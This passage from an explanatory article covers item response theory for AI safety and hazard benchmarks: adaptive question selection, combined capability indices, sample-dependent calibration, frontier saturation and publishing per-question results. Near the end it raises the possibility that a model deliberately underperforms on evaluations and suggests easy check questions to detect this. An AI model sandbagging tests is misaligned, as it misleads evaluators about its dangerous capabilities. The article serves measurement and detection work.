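Suppose every question has a = 2, nobody can guess, and the tester initially assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

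| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 |

The fourth question would have a difficulty near 0.6. A weaker model that failed the first question would get easier ones instead. The two models' raw scores would mean different things, but their ability estimates would still be comparable if the question parameters were accurate.

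*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced the version that Spagliardi and colleagues used. On MMLU, it gave more valid and less variable results than other methods while using one-fiftieth as many questions. The paper's analysis attributed the higher validity to estimating ability with item response theory, and the lower variation to choosing questions adaptively.

The savings in the two safety studies depend on what the alternative is. On three benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores from about ten adaptive questions with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random ones. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues found similar limits:

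| Benchmark | Questions used | Agreement with full ranking, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024, harmful requests | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| WMDP biology | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| WMDP biology | 234 of 1,273 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On WMDP, adaptive selection was only slightly better than drawing questions at random. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

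Shortening a multiple-choice test also saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to give 29 models all of WMDP's biology questions and more than 11,000 from SafetyBench. Adaptive selection would save much more on long tasks or on answers that human experts have to grade, but testers would first need results from enough models to estimate each task's difficulty.

These agreement figures also come from groups of ten models drawn at random from the whole sample. A short test could always rank a leading model above a small open one, yet rank the top two no better than chance. For the strongest model, an adaptive test soon runs out of suitable questions. If the hardest question is two units below the model's ability and has a = 1, the selection rule will choose it, but it will provide less than half the information of a well-matched question.

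### Combining many tests into one index

A developer may report a new model's scores on different tests from the ones an older model took. A combined index puts these results on one scale by treating each test much as item response theory treats a single question. SecureBio publishes one such index, the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the Epoch index combines around 40 benchmarks into a single capability scale.

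In a simple version, each test has a difficulty, and the curve above, with a = 1 and c = 0, gives each model's expected score. Suppose an older model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one, and a newer model scores 73% on the medium test and 12% on a hard one. The older model is one unit below the medium test's difficulty and the newer model is one unit above it, so the newer model is two units ahead. The easy and hard tests can also be placed on the same scale, although neither model took all three tests.

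This chain can extend over several generations of tests, so progress remains visible after the early ones saturate. But for the strongest models, the index depends on the tests that can still separate them. If two new models score at the ceiling on nine tests and differ on a tenth, nearly all the evidence for ranking them comes from the tenth.

The method also assumes that one ability explains all the scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models' abilities on their eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests were strongly negatively correlated with one that rewards answering harmless requests, so averaging those results would cancel out real differences.

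Biology tests probably conflict less with one another, but they may all measure general ability more than biology. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) studied Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test with sections on biology, chemistry and other subjects. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. The paper's simulations suggest that the analysis would have detected clearly distinct abilities in different subjects, but not small differences.

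In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the ability extracted by ordinary statistical methods was often little more than a proxy for model size. Including model size in the statistical analysis produced abilities that were easier to interpret.

One remedy is to estimate several abilities together. Ai2, an AI research institute, did this for safety benchmarks and found that one, XSTest, measured partly safety and partly general reasoning. Researchers could analyze biology tests in a similar way to look for an ability specific to biology.

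A biology index could also be tested with a known-groups check. It should rank O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model below the unfiltered one, even though the two are similar in general ability. An index that gave them the same value would be a poor measure of hazardous biological knowledge. A generally more capable model may still be more dangerous, but a developer wouldn't need a biology index to detect that.

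### Estimates that belong to a sample of models

A question's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular set of models answered it. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating either as a fixed property of the question. Every model of 2026 may pass a question that separated the models of 2024. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need a new calibration.

When few models are tested, the questions that seem to separate them best look better than they are. If a question happens to divide the sampled models perfectly into strong and weak, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions using one half and checked them on the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination, or 76% when the researchers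 built in the assumption that extreme values are unlikely. That is still a substantial loss, even though the study used far more models than most hazard tests have.

Models are also less independent than human test-takers. Of the 192 models in that study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. If all 36 shared a misconception, it could lower the share of correct answers on a question by up to 19 percentage points. The question might then seem to measure ability when it mostly separates Qwen models from the others. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with those of another model in the sample.

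However, when *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeated its MMLU-Pro analysis with 122 models, resampling them and leaving out one developer at a time, the difficulty and discrimination estimates stayed relatively stable. Simple statistics from a broad sample of models can therefore be reliable enough to find saturated or suspect questions, even if the exact ranking of the best questions is not reliable.

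### Too few models at the top

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the questions that matter most for frontier models. If only 5 of 192 models pass a question, the Wilson interval for the pass rate among similar models runs from about 1% to 6%. Those five models may also be closely related, and one lucky answer would noticeably change the question's estimated difficulty.

Sharma and colleagues' study shows the problem in a real test. They started with 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and kept the 29 models that had answers to nearly all of them. All 29 got the same 85 questions wrong, so the analysis could use only the other 428. The test's precision was highest for models of moderate ability and dropped sharply for the strongest ones. With so few models, some estimates, including the ability at which the test was most precise, changed with the computer's random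 starting point.

The 85 unsolved questions can't help rank those 29 models, but they might separate future ones. If the answer keys are right, the test may therefore have more room at the top than the published curve suggests. It may also be less precise at the lower end than the curve suggests, because the curve has no guessing parameter and the models averaged 17% correct, the score expected from blind guessing with six options. The questions have between 2 and 21 options, so the exact effect is uncertain.

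*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, left models more room to improve. The strongest model tested had an estimated ability of about 1.63, and many of the 820 questions had a difficulty above that.

When every model passes a question, no method can use the results to tell the models apart. As with METR's time horizons, the ability estimate for a model that passes everything has no upper limit. A tester can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare. But two models with identical answers will still get identical estimates, and the exact figure will depend largely on that assumption.

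### Publishing results question by question

All of these methods require data on which model got which question right, but developers usually publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers should release these per-question results by default. Its public collection, OpenEval, already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

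The paper answers two objections to publication. Test questions could leak into training data, but restricted access or a delayed release would reduce that risk. Publication would also take work, but mainly to check and convert files, because the developer has already generated the answers.

Hazard tests pose a further difficulty because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Ho and Berg found that companies often reveal very little about their non-public biological tests or the results. They accept that companies may be withholding details partly to avoid spreading hazardous information, but doubt that this is the only reason.

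A developer could publish a table showing which questions each model answered correctly, with code numbers in place of the question text so that the table would give an attacker almost no useful information. This would be enough to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, find saturated questions and compare two models question by question.

Response patterns alone would not be enough to explain why the questions separate models. OpenEval analysed 1,000 questions from a test of basic deduction, in which a model reads which animals fear which others and must say what a particular animal is afraid of. The response patterns formed three clusters, but reading the questions was the only way to see that the clusters corresponded to the correct answers. Every question with the answer "sheep", for example, fell into the same cluster. Models apparently differed in which animals they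 tended to name as well as in deduction. For a hazard test, vetted outside experts would need access to the questions to make a similar discovery.

### What a selected test leaves out

Keeping only the questions that best separate models can change what a test measures. Suppose a biology test has 60 questions on planning experiments and 40 on diagnosing failed ones. Every frontier model answers all the planning questions correctly, so the models differ only on diagnosis. Keeping only the questions that separate them would remove planning from the test. A model that scored 80% on the full test would now score 50%, and the test would no longer show whether a new model was bad at planning.

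Testers can prevent this by setting a quota of questions for each topic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results suggest why quotas matter. Their 25-question test of truthfulness reproduced the ranking on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.73. When they spread 25 questions over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. A test with quotas includes some questions that barely separate the models, but its score keeps more of its original meaning.

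The saturated questions are also useful for detecting unexpected failures. A new model that does poorly on questions every recent model answers well may lack knowledge that an attacker would need, or it may be refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming. A developer can keep a broad set of these easy questions as a check and use a separate, harder set to rank models.

The questions that best separate models may do so for the wrong reason. Selecting questions based on O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, would have favoured the WMDP questions that are easiest to guess from the options alone. Before testers use a selected set to judge how dangerous a model is, they therefore need experts to read the questions and say what a model must know to answer each one.
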